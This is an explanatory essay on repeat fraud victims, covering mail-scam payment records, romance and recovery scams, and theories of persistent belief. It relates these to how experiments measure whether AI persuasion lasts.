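# Chronic scam victims and the durability of AI persuasion

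## Repeat fraud and the usual test of AI persuasion

Repeat fraud victimization means losing money to fraud more than once, whether to the same fraudster or to different ones. A few people lose money dozens or even hundreds of times. In *Combating romance fraud* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and payment firms in the UK, describes a customer who made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000. This was one of 60 romance fraud cases the FCA reviewed. By contrast, a typical participant in research on artificial intelligence (AI) persuasion has one session, rating a political statement before and after exchanging messages with a chatbot for about 15 minutes.

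In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that persuasive chatbots could free scammers from their dependence on human workers. But the usual experiment measures how far a person's rating has moved by the end of a chat. It doesn't show whether such a shift ever grows into the kind of belief that keeps someone paying through 403 payments. What would a test have to measure to detect lasting belief change, or dependence (reliance that is hard to stop and that displaces other people or one's own judgement)?

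No study appears to have directly compared chronic scam victims with users of persuasive AI, so any answer that draws on fraud has to be inferred from two separate literatures. Fraud researchers have payment records, bank files and interviews, which can cover years. But the victims were not randomly assigned to encounter a fraudster, so it is hard to separate the effects of the fraud from traits the victims already had. AI persuasion researchers do assign people at random and can therefore identify what caused a change, but usually only within a single sitting.

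### What counts as repeat fraud

Organisations count repeat fraud in different ways. The FCA defines repeat victimisation as suffering the same type of crime "on separate occasions", so 403 payments to one fraudster count as one fraud. In 15% of its cases, the person had already fallen for romance fraud, or another fraud in which customers send the money themselves, while a customer of the same firm.

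Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, used databases that US postal inspectors had seized from mail scammers. They counted each payment as a separate incident and reserved the term "chronic victim" for people who had responded more than 20 times. The British customer would exceed that threshold many times over. Both ways of counting are defensible, but the rates of repeat victimization they produce are not comparable.

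Other organisations use "chronic" more loosely. The FINRA Foundation, a US investor-education charity, worked with AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, on *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021), which sets no numerical threshold for the word. *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, by the US bank Synovus, applies "chronic" to any earlier victim whom a scammer targets again.

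The frauds differ mainly in how much contact they require. In a prize scam, the operator writes to say that the recipient has won a lottery, a sweepstake or a car, and asks for a fee before the prize can arrive. In a psychic scam, a supposed clairvoyant writes claiming to know something important about the recipient's future, and charges to reveal it. Neither scam requires a relationship with the victim, but both require addresses. Operators trade, rent and sell the details of people who have paid, on what Langton and colleagues call "suckers lists". Someone who pays once therefore gets more letters, and a twenty-first payment partly reflects how many letters that person has received.

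Romance fraud is getting money from someone by faking a romantic or close personal relationship with them. According to the FCA, fraudsters often spend weeks or months gaining trust before they ask for money, and they tend to start with small sums. The FCA's cases included fake friendships, and in some cases the fraudster and victim had met in person. City of London Police put the average loss at £11,222.

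Romance baiting begins in the same way, but the fraudster then steers the victim into a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. Fraudsters call this "pig butchering" and speak of fattening up their victims before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024), the international police organisation, considers that term stigmatizing and asked for "romance baiting" to replace it.

Recovery scams target people who have already lost money to fraud. Someone posing as a lawyer or an investigator offers to get it back for a fee. The victim may no longer believe the first fraudster at all, and may pay the second one for that reason. So a person can be a repeat victim even if no single belief lasted from one scam to the next.

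### How the standard experiment works

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the same basic design as most AI persuasion studies. A participant reads a position on UK policy and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to either a persuasive conversation, in which their partner argues for the position, or a neutral chat with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and one reply, and half ended within 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rates the same position again. The researchers define the persuasive effect as the average second rating in the persuasive group minus the average in the neutral group.

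The neutral group is needed because people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as thinking about the issue a little longer or placing the slider carelessly the first time. This happens in both groups, so subtracting the neutral group's change removes it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating, which narrows the margin of error.

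In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked three questions about each issue before and after the conversation, so that the result depended less on a single answer. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbot dialogues, the researchers added distractor questions and written reflections so that participants would be less likely to merely echo what they had just read. They still collected every rating soon after the chat, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell a lasting change of view from temporary compliance. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) see this as a common weakness, because existing studies often measure only the shift that follows one exposure.

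### Immediate effects, follow-up effects and retention

To see how the main measures fit together, suppose 100 people have a persuasive conversation and 100 have a neutral one. A month later, 80 from each group answer again.

| Average agreement, 0–100 | Before | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat, all 100 | 50 | 61 | unknown |
| Neutral chat, all 100 | 50 | 51 | unknown |
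| Persuasive chat, the 80 who return | 50 | 59 | 55 |
| Neutral chat, the 80 who return | 50 | 51 | 51 |

The immediate effect is the difference between the groups right after the conversation, here 61 minus 51, or 10 points. The follow-up effect is the same difference a month later, 55 minus 51, or 4 points.

Retention is the follow-up effect divided by the immediate effect *in the same people*. Among those who returned, the immediate effect was 8 points (59 minus 51) and the follow-up effect was 4, so retention is 50%. Dividing by the full sample's immediate effect of 10 points would give 40%, but part of the apparent decay would come from a change in who was answering.

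Matching people in this way does not correct for attrition, the loss of participants before follow-up. The whole persuaded group averaged 61, so the 20 people who never came back must have averaged 69. The conversation had moved them more than the others, and nobody knows what they would have answered a month later. Assuming the missing members of the neutral group stayed at 51, the follow-up effect for the whole sample would be 6.8 points (68% retention) if the missing persuaded people were still at 69, and 3.2 points (32% retention) if they had slid back to 51. Researchers call this bounding. Hackenburg and colleagues used it in 2026, along with reweighting, which gives more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones.

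Dropout in actual studies ranges from trivial to severe. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out between random assignment and the second rating. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes a follow-up after 14 to 16 days, for which 47 people returned and six did not. Carrillo and colleagues asked much more of participants, who had to complete four conversations, each a week apart. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. Those who finished may well like talking to chatbots more than those who dropped out, which would matter a great deal in a study of dependence.

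Studies use different scales, so their effects can't be compared directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only seven studies, yet their outcomes include 5-point, 7-point and 101-point scales as well as yes-or-no measures. Researchers usually put effects in a common unit by dividing them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If the SD in the invented example is 25 points, the immediate effect of 10 points is 0.4 SD. On a 7-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.6 of a point is also 0.4 SD. But in a like-minded sample with an SD of 12.5, the same 10 points would be 0.8 SD, even though nobody had moved any further.

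Retention is a ratio, so 50% can mean that an effect fell from ten points to five or from one point to half a point. Retention figures measured one month and ten months after the conversation are also not comparable.

All of these measures are averages, whatever unit they use, so they do not show how an effect is distributed across people. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The difference may not matter much for most political questions, but it matters here because chronic victims are a minority even among people who have lost money to fraud. An average across a whole sample could easily hide a similar minority among the users of an AI system.

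### Four meanings of "durable"

A durable effect of persuasion can be any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

In the plainest sense, persuasion is durable if the new opinion persists, which researchers measure by asking people again later. Hackenburg and colleagues waited a month in the 2025 experiments and between five and ten months in the 2026 ones. But an opinion can last because nothing has challenged it. Someone who discusses planning law with an AI in January and answers a survey in June may not have heard any arguments about it in between.

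Resistance to correction is a different property. Entrenchment is a belief's resistance to good contrary evidence, as distinct from how strongly the person states it, and measuring it takes a corrective challenge: a step in which someone presents contrary evidence and the researcher records whether the belief gives way. This is the property that makes chronic fraud so hard to interrupt. The FINRA Foundation lists among its hypotheses that many victims trust the con more than their own family, and that refusal to recognise a scam can be a major barrier to helping them. (The project drew on a literature review, expert workshops and only eight interviews with victims, relatives and friends.)

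A test of entrenchment would have someone else challenge a belief that the AI had instilled. AI studies seldom include such a step. Carrillo and colleagues come close. They had a chatbot point out fallacies in participants' arguments, then asked how well those arguments had held up, but the beliefs being challenged were ones participants already held, and the AI was the challenger.

Persuasion can also be durable in the sense that people keep acting on it. Fraud researchers mostly see this kind, because scammers and banks record payments. The nearest equivalent in the AI work is a donation. After one of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and about four and a half months later they gave them another chance to donate. An action that costs money is in one respect better evidence than a slider rating, but it is still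 an imperfect guide to belief. One interviewee told Langton and colleagues about a parent who had mailed $5 or $10 at a time over many years, probably seeing each payment as a small risk that might pay off. Someone like that can keep paying despite doubting the letters, and payments can also stop only because the money has run out.

Finally, the person may keep returning to the source, whatever it argues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) treats this as a separate outcome. The researchers had people share their emotions with an AI, then asked whether they would choose an AI or a human the next time. That preference can shift without any change of opinion. The researchers recognised that the answers might reflect only a recent experience, because they had asked straight after the conversation. They then ran a month-long experiment with daily use, in collaboration with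 OpenAI.

Returning is harder to interpret in fraud. People who receive prize letters do not have to look for them. The FCA found that some romance-fraud victims began to pay from accounts at other firms, which looks much more like seeking out the fraudster. But it also found that fraudsters told victims where to open accounts, so a payment record alone does not show whose idea the new account was.

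## Twenty years of mail-scam records: who pays again

Payment records are good evidence of how often people pay again, though they can't show why someone paid. The largest collection comes from customer databases that US postal inspectors seized from four mail-scam operations. Two sent letters in the names of psychics, Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort. The other two, Fennel-Kern and Data Matrix Inc., ran fake sweepstakes and lotteries. Each database recorded the date and amount of every payment and the payer's name and address. Langton and colleagues merged the databases, which run from 1999 to 2018, and counted 1,383,755 victims in the United States, 11,870,085 payments and $347 million in losses.

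Surveys count only the frauds that people remember, recognise as fraud and are willing to admit. Someone who still expects the prize to arrive will truthfully say that nobody has defrauded them, so surveys are likely to miss the people whose belief has lasted longest. Older victims are also less likely than younger ones to acknowledge a fraud when asked. The scammers' records avoid both problems because they list everyone who sent money, whatever they believed.

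Names in the records were often misspelled or reversed, so the researchers trained matching software to decide which entries belonged to the same person, then checked samples by hand. About 0.4% of the resulting identities combined different people, and the estimated rate of missed matches was at least 2.9%. The researchers also dropped 2.8 million Data Matrix payments that they could not trace to a name. Missed matches and dropped payments make repeat payment look rarer than it was. The limit to four operations has the same effect, since a person who paid once in these records may have paid many times elsewhere.

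### Most of the money came from a few people

About 62% of the victims paid more than once, and the average was nine payments. The table divides the victims into three groups. The figures for the middle group are calculated from the totals that Langton and colleagues published.

| Number of payments | Share of victims | Average payments each | Average loss each | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
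| 1 | 38% | 1 | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | about 6 | about $160 | 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | 59 | $1,771 | 62% |

Very few victims made close to the average number of payments. More than half paid only once or twice, while the chronic victims, 8.8% of the total, averaged 59.

The average doesn't show how concentrated the payments are. Among 1,000 victims in the same proportions, the 88 chronic victims make 5,192 payments, and the other 912 make roughly 3,390, or fewer than four each. The overall average is 8.6 payments. A scam in which all 1,000 people paid eight or nine times would have the same average and no chronic victims. If the 88 doubled their payments and nobody else changed, the average would rise to 13.8, which could be mistaken for a change across the whole group, while the median would stay at two. To find the change, a researcher has to look separately at the people who pay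 most.

Chronic victims who make many payments can have modest or ruinous losses. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), an early analysis of the same seized records, covers the 10,000 people who had paid most often. They had each made between 82 and 562 payments, were 78 years old on average, and had lost about $4,700 each. The British romance-fraud customer made 403 payments, which is within that range, but lost many times as much in a single year.

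Mail-scam victims' losses grew mainly because they paid more often, rather than because the payments grew. In the sweepstakes and lottery scams, the average payment was $24 the first time, $22 the second, and $25 after the twentieth. In the psychic scams, it rose from $20 to $32 at the second payment and then gradually to $37. A victim could pay for years without getting an alarmingly large request, unlike a romance-fraud victim whose small early payments lead to large ones.

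Langton and colleagues found that 81% of victims in the four databases had paid only one operation, an average of four times. The 1% who had paid all four operations averaged 85 payments. Some of that difference is inevitable, because paying all four takes at least four payments, but 85 is far above that minimum.

### Older victims pay again more often

The two psychic scams asked for dates of birth, supposedly to give a more accurate reading, so ages are available for 960,295 people. Victims were 61 on average when they first paid, and 32% were already over 70, according to *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. People in their 80s were about 15% of victims but made 27% of payments and suffered about 30% of losses.

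Part of this could be because older people had already paid more often and were on more mailing lists. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, therefore used a statistical model to compare the risk of another payment among people who had already made the same number of payments. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk, and those in their 20s had a 24% lower risk. A 9% difference is small for any one payment, but it can recur with each payment and add up over dozens of them.

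In *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), which draws on the same databases, people in their 60s and 70s had higher odds of paying more than one scam compared with people in their 50s, while those aged 80 and over had lower odds. The analysis could not adjust for the number of letters each person received, because the scammers recorded payments but not unanswered letters. If they wrote more often to older people, the extra mail could explain some or all of the extra risk.

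### Were chronic victims different from the start?

Criminologists have two explanations for why the same people become victims again. Risk heterogeneity means some people were at higher risk from the start because of their character, habits or circumstances. State dependence means the first crime itself raises the risk of the next. In *Personal Fraud*, Titus and Gover applied both explanations to fraud and thought both probably contribute, but they knew of no data directly on the question.

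The comparison with AI depends on which explanation is right. If chronic victims were unusually susceptible all along, their history is mainly useful for identifying who is at risk. If the fraud made them more susceptible, prolonged persuasion can change a person, and a test would need to check for that change.

The average gap between the first and second payments was 201 days, while from the twenty-first payment onward it was 20 days. These averages come from different sets of people, because only people who pay often reach a twenty-first payment. The shorter gap therefore doesn't by itself show state dependence, in which each payment makes the next one easier.

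The average gap between payments can shrink even if no victim starts paying faster. In a hypothetical group of 100 victims, 90 pay twice, 220 days apart, and then stop, while the other ten pay 21 times, always 20 days apart. The average gap is 200 days between the first and second payments but 20 days between the twentieth and twenty-first, when only the fast payers are left. That is a drop of 90%, almost exactly the drop in the real records.

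Following the same people over time would remove this problem. One could check whether people who made at least twenty-one payments already had a short gap between their first two. If so, the average gap would have shrunk mostly because people with longer gaps dropped out. If their own gaps shortened over time, something about them or their situation must have changed.

Even then, the change might be in how much mail they received. Langton and colleagues point out that the gaps between payments may partly reflect how often the operations sent letters. Someone who answers one letter in twenty and receives three a month will pay roughly every 200 days. If that person starts receiving thirty a month and still answers one in twenty, they will pay roughly every 20 days.

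The trade in victim lists makes such an increase likely. Besides recovery scams, Titus and Gover describe "reload" schemes, in which fraudsters use the lists to try the same or a similar scam on victims again. Postal inspectors now warn about this trade in their letters to victims.

This is state dependence, since the first payment raises the risk of the second, but the only change may be that more fraudsters have the victim's address, with no change in the victim's beliefs. Growing trust in the fraudster would also be state dependence, and it is much closer to what people fear from persuasive AI. The mail-scam databases cannot distinguish these two explanations, because that would require a record of every letter sent as well as every payment received.

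The pattern continued after the four operations were shut down. Between July 2021 and January 2023, postal inspectors intercepted envelopes on their way to suspected scammers. The 16,903 usable return addresses came from only 2,857 households, and 2,000 of those households (70%) were already in the old databases, which end in 2018. Two later batches of addresses had markedly different rates of repetition, so the 70% figure may not apply to mail-scam victims in general. Previous payments also predicted new ones. In the control group of a trial of warning letters, 32% of the households from the old databases paid again within four months, compared with 9% of households from which inspectors had intercepted only one envelope. Either a lasting susceptibility or a lasting place on the lists would produce this result.

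Other studies have reached different results. In *It Happened Again* (2024), Snyder and Golladay compared one-time and repeat victims in a US government fraud survey and found some support for state dependence and less for risk heterogeneity. But a trait that predates the first fraud will look unimportant if the survey measures it poorly.

*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) has the advantage of measuring vulnerability before the fraud. In 2018, participants in a long-running study of Americans over 50 answered six questions about their financial awareness and psychological vulnerability around money. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a fraud from before 2018, then looked at who reported one in 2022. Of the people with the highest vulnerability scores, 12.5% did, compared with 1.9% of those with the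 lowest. This is evidence that susceptibility can come before fraud, but it is thin. Only 19 of the 304 participants reported a fraud, and the question went back only five years, so older frauds could have shaped some of the scores. The researchers also didn't ask how many times anyone had paid, so the results bear on who becomes a victim and only indirectly on who becomes a chronic one.

Random assignment would settle the matter most cleanly. Nobody can ethically assign people to be defrauded for the first time, but AI researchers could randomly assign some people to one persuasive conversation and others to ten.

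### What victims reported and what inspectors saw

The payment records contain almost nothing about the victims' lives, so in 2023 the researchers sent a questionnaire to 4,081 addresses from which inspectors had intercepted payments. A $2 bill was visible through the envelope window. They received 934 completed surveys, a response rate of 23%. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 823 usable responses from people aged 60 or over.

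More than a third of these people reported no fraud in the previous year, even though every address was on the inspectors' list. Some may have forgotten or been hiding something, but in other cases the victim's spouse may have filled in the form, since the inspectors knew only the household. Some of the payments also dated from 2021 or early 2022, outside the year the survey asked about.

The rest reported between one incident and 50, the survey's maximum, across five kinds of fraud. Loneliness was one of the strongest predictors, with each extra point on a three-point scale associated with 46% more reported incidents. People who had bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards in the past month reported 50% more than people who had bought neither. People with more frequent risky habits, such as entering prize draws, answering unknown callers and staying on the line with telemarketers, also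 reported more incidents. People who couldn't find $2,000 in an emergency did too, although repeated fraud could itself leave someone short of money.

Social contact did not seem to protect respondents. Those who lived with others, saw friends and family often or asked trusted people for financial advice reported about as many incidents as those who didn't. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may not discuss the offers, perhaps because scammers tell them to keep quiet, or that they may hear about some frauds from people they trust. Age made no clear difference either, but this analysis included only people aged 60 or older and relied on self-reported incidents.

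Some predictors change when victimization is measured by what inspectors observed. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) analyzed all 934 respondents twice, first using the number of incidents people reported and then the number of mail payments inspectors had observed in 2022 and 2023. Lottery play and a taste for financial risk predicted both counts. Loneliness and risky habits such as answering unknown callers predicted only the self-reports, while low social engagement predicted only the observed payments.

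The researchers conclude that self-reports are an imperfect measure of actual victimization. Lonely people may be more likely to recognise or disclose fraud. But the self-reports also include investment, charity and romance frauds, which may reach people by phone or online, while the observed count includes only payments by post. Loneliness might matter more for frauds that offer a relationship than for prize letters.

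The evidence on companionship is even weaker. Langton and colleagues report that households in the old databases were significantly more likely than new victims to lack companionship frequently. Yet among those who answered the question, including only 50 new victims, 22% of the long-term group and 24% of the new victims said they "often" lacked it. With those who said "some of the time" included, the figures were 60% and 54%. Even a clear difference would not show whether the lack of companionship or the victimization came first, as the researchers acknowledge. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, describes people who withdrew socially after a fraud, often out of shame and lost trust, and reports worse social difficulties among those who had gone through repeated or prolonged fraud.

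## Why chronic victims go on believing, and how they become isolated

Researchers rely on accounts from victims, relatives and professionals, usually given long after the first payment, to learn what victims believed when they paid and why warnings didn't stop them. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychological research on who is susceptible to fraud, and how scammers lure them, as "just emerging". Much of the work on long-running frauds is small interview studies. Like surveys, these tend to miss people who still believe in the fraud, so relatives often speak for them.

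### A model and eight interviews

In 2020 the FINRA Foundation and AARP set out to explain chronic victimization specifically, and hired a consultancy, Heart+Mind Strategies. The consultants based their hypotheses on published research, interviews with five specialists in fraud and addiction, and a two-hour online workshop with 13 experts. They then conducted the eight interviews with victims, relatives and friends, and held a second workshop with 12 experts.

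Their main hypothesis was that circumstances such as bereavement, isolation, money trouble or failing health keep chronic victims susceptible. They also suggested that victims keep hoping the scam will pay off and, if it doesn't, hope the next offer will. The more involved someone becomes, the harder it is to get out. Many don't know they are in a fraud, so they don't see themselves as victims. The consultants had expected chronic victims to resemble addicts, but decided that victims were less likely than addicts to be aware of what they were doing and where it led.

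The consultants said the interviews supported the main hypothesis, but the support is weak because all eight interviews were about fraud victims. Many people who never pay a scammer are also bereaved, lonely or short of money. Without interviews with similar people who had paid once and stopped, nobody can tell whether these circumstances set chronic victims apart.

The consultants then adapted a model by the behaviour researcher BJ Fogg, in which a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt come together. They called the prompt a trigger and added a fourth element, the person's situation. In one of their cases, a woman they call Anne described her husband, a scientist whose patents had never made him rich. He was outgoing, but in later life he was rather isolated at home (the situation). A sweepstakes scam promised him a windfall (the trigger). He wanted to pay for his grandchildren's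 education, give large sums to charities he had always supported, and free Anne from worrying about money (the motivation). He also had money to send (the ability).

His family told him he hadn't won. Anne recalled that the longer it went on, "the more committed he became to showing us" that they were all wrong. The model applies equally to his first and last payments, so it doesn't explain why the objections seemed to strengthen his belief. It is more useful for finding places to intervene, such as a payment delay, which limits someone's ability to pay regardless of what they believe.

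### Hope and sunk costs

Peter Lichtenberg, a neuropsychologist who co-wrote the 2026 review, compares chronic victims to gamblers. In AARP's *It Can Be Agony When a Loved One Is a Scam Victim*, he explains that they believe the payoff is still there, however much they have lost. For someone like Anne's husband, a payout would also justify every earlier payment and prove the family wrong.

*Winning and losing* provides some direct evidence of this hope. British researchers interviewed three older victims of mass-marketing fraud after officials had explained the fraud to them. One woman was still certain that her win was genuine and that criminals had "somehow got involved" afterwards. Her belief is hard to dislodge because she can accept most of what the officials told her, including that criminals took her money, and still think there is a prize. A man claiming to be a criminal investigator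 had since contacted her about the original scam. He was part of the scam too, and the researchers think he renewed her hope of getting the money.

People can also keep hoping without believing much. The only man in the study had heard that he had won hundreds of millions of euros in a competition he never entered. On the morning of his interview, he had posted another £5. Psychologists call this a "long-odds gamble", in which the person senses that something is wrong with the offer but pays in case it is genuine. If the prize is £100 million, a £5 payment breaks even on average when the letter has a one in 20 million chance of being genuine. So a warning could persuade someone that the letter is almost certainly fake without stopping the £5 payments.

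Marti DeLiema, a gerontologist who worked on the mail-scam databases, points to sunk costs. People who have already spent a lot of time and money are reluctant to stop, she told AARP, because "accepting that it's a scam means all that is a loss". In an actual fraud, the effect of these past losses is hard to separate from hope about what the next payment might bring. Suppose a fraudster promises that one last fee of £500 will release a prize of £50,000. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to pay, even if they have never paid before. To isolate the effect of sunk costs, a researcher would have to compare people who were equally confident in the prize and faced the same fee, but had paid different amounts in the past.

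The interviews don't allow that comparison. One person in *Winning and losing* posted thousands of pounds at a time, while the scammers kept changing their story and asking for more money to cover tax on the prize. The researchers suggest that the victim kept paying because of what they had already put in. Each new story may also have made the prize seem close.

### Company, occupation and status

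Some victims get attention or standing from the fraud even if the money never arrives. Joyce, another of the FINRA Foundation's interviewees, was afraid of growing old alone. The men who defrauded her online sent love cards and constant texts, and wanted to know everything about her. Chris, who had worked as a custodian for nearly 30 years and lived from paycheck to paycheck, felt he had connected with the people at a property company, who flew him to New York to meet them. Evidence that an investment is worthless does not replace that attention or standing.

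In *Winning and losing*, a widow described the scam as a distraction from her grief. The callers knew about her husband and told her that they were sorry for her loss and that there was no hurry. "Took me over really," she said. One victim's routine was "like a little job". Two or three times a month, the victim withdrew cash from the bank, brought it home by bus, pulled it up a hill in a trolley and parcelled it up for the scammers.

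All three victims stayed involved after officials had explained the fraud. The man kept sending small sums. One woman kept answering the scammers' calls and let them think she might pay again, hoping to give investigators time to catch them. The other woman became a "mail marshal", collecting her scam letters and handing them to trading standards officers, which let her keep the same routine safely. Her case looks more like dependence on an activity than an entrenched belief. A researcher who only counted how often people dealt with scam mail could not tell her apart from the man who was still paying.

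The cases of three people from one part of England can show that this happens, but not how often. The larger survey of American mail-scam households gave mixed results on loneliness.

The FINRA Foundation also suggests that a fraud can deepen the need that drew the victim in. The victim feels loved, important or about to be rich until the fraud collapses, then feels worse than before and is more open to the next offer. This would be a psychological form of state dependence, separate from the trade in victims' addresses. The explanation is plausible, but to confirm it researchers would have to measure people's loneliness or despair before and after a fraud, and the consultants spoke to people only afterwards.

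### Cognitive decline

The FINRA Foundation warns against underestimating cognitive decline in older victims. Possible signs it lists include pushing relatives away, becoming more secretive and refusing to consider other explanations even after enormous losses. But a fraudster could produce all of these behaviors in a healthy person, so they are poor evidence of decline on their own.

Studies that use cognitive tests are more informative. Hanoch and colleagues describe one that followed more than 420 older people without dementia in the Chicago area. Those whose cognition declined faster over five and a half years were more susceptible to scams. Among 935 older people in another study, those less aware of scams were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease over the next six years or so. Poor judgement about scams may therefore be an early sign of the disease.

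The connection is far from complete. In a third study, of more than 600 older people without dementia, 24% made financial and other decisions markedly better or worse than their cognitive ability would suggest. Financial loss may also contribute to cognitive decline, since people who suffer catastrophic losses have a higher risk of later decline and dementia. Most of this research concerns who is susceptible to a scam in the first place, not whether decline makes people resist correction once they believe one.

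A case in the same review shows how hard it is to identify a single cause. Mr. Lee, a divorced 82-year-old and retired engineer, sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks to a woman who had promised that they would inherit $15 million if they married. His bank's president and an FBI agent tried to explain the scam to him. He didn't believe them, and set off to drive 1,000 miles to the city where she claimed to live, stopping only when he had an accident. A psychological evaluation found early cognitive decline, severe depression, and a feeling that he had lost his status. Any of these might have helped him go on believing in a rich new marriage despite the warnings.

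### Self-image and cognitive dissonance

Anthony Pratkanis, a social psychologist, thinks many chronic victims fall into a "rationalization trap". Someone who considers themselves smart or capable finds signs that they have been scammed. Admitting it would bring shame and depression, so they ignore the signs and go on feeling good about themselves. Pratkanis thinks this choice is subconscious, so the victim isn't necessarily lying to anyone.

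AARP presents this idea alongside the case of Sherri Tyson, a widow who lost $350,000 to a supposed diamond magnate named Gerald. Her daughter, the journalist April Helm, showed her evidence that Gerald was lying, asked relatives to step in, interviewed her on a podcast and arranged a visit from federal law enforcement, but none of it worked. The rationalization trap could explain this, but Helm also recalled that she had never seen her mother so happy. Tyson may have been protecting the relationship more than her opinion of herself.

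Other evidence is similarly ambiguous. In Discover Magazine's *Scammers Use Modern Tech and Psychology to Manipulate Their Victims*, a researcher named Wang reports that many victims kept justifying the relationship after noticing inconsistencies. One person in *Winning and losing* felt inadequate and gullible after recognising the fraud. This shows that admitting a fraud can be painful, but not that fear of the pain kept anyone from admitting it sooner.

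Pratkanis's explanation closely follows the theory of cognitive dissonance. According to this theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their actions, and they try to relieve it, often by changing what they think. Decades of research support the theory, but some of its most famous evidence has recently come into question.

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from induced compliance experiments. Researchers have students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They instruct some students to write it and remind others that they are free to refuse. The theory predicts that students in the second group will change their minds more, because they can't blame the essay on an order. A fraud victim who paid voluntarily is in a somewhat similar position.

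In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect, 2.4 SD, with only ten students in each group. The replication recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer to do so, as intended, but it made no difference to their attitudes, which differed between the two groups by −0.03 SD.

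Students who freely wrote an essay against their own view did end up 0.26 SD more favourable to the policy than students who wrote about something neutral, and those who were instructed to write against their view moved about as far. Dissonance could explain this, since both groups also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group. But people may also persuade themselves just by thinking up arguments. If so, relatives who repeatedly drew Anne's husband into debates might have strengthened his belief by giving him practice at defending it, though nobody has tested this on fraud victims.

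Critics of the replication noticed that students who had only followed instructions still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt dissonance too, which would explain why the groups didn't differ. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in the equivalent group and still reported support for the theory. They also found that nearly all the earlier studies had fewer than 35 people per group, and often about ten, which makes large but unreliable results more likely.

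Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. A more serious problem with using it to explain fraud victims' behavior is that it allows several ways to relieve dissonance. People might change their attitude, decide that the matter is trivial or deny responsibility, so the theory fits a victim who insists that the prize is coming, one who shrugs off the loss and one who blames the bank. Unless it can predict how a particular victim will respond, it explains persistence only after the fact.

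Waiting for a prize that never comes is closer to the situation in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area who had predicted that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the group. They reported that when neither came, the believers became more committed and started seeking converts.

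*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is false and that the researchers knew it. Martin's group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its members quickly abandoned the prophecy. The researchers had also interfered with the group, for example by fabricating psychic messages. One of them, Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. Several later studies of other groups found that failed prophecies weakened conviction or recruitment.

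Not everyone thinks this does much damage to the theory. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to their belief in UFOs even though the prophecy failed. Kelly has a stricter standard, under which only belief in that specific prophecy, or in Martin's reinterpretation of it, should count. The same distinction matters in fraud. Someone may accept that one prize letter was fake and still trust the next one, or accept that Gerald was an impostor and keep looking for love on the same website. If a corrective challenge covered only the specific claim, both cases would count as successes.

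Kelly also points out that groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than those that fall apart. Fraud researchers face a similar bias. AARP notes that most victims eventually recognise a scam, but those who do so quickly and tell nobody will not come to the attention of police, social workers or interviewers. People who cling to the belief may therefore be much rarer among victims than in the published cases.

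### How the circle closes

Victims often become isolated by keeping a secret for what seems a good reason. The FINRA Foundation found that many say nothing at first because they want to surprise their families. In *Winning and losing*, two of the three victims planned to share their winnings with relatives. The fraudster may not have to ask for secrecy, and the people most likely to object don't know what is happening.

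Secrecy can also look like protection. One of Joyce's online suitors told her he didn't want to meet her family because he was embarrassed that they knew he had borrowed money from her, and she wanted to spare him. Hanoch and colleagues describe an impostor scam in which a supposed CIA officer convinced the journalist Charlotte Cowles that her savings would be safe only if she spoke to no one. She handed over $50,000. Some victims also mislead their bank about the reasons for their payments.

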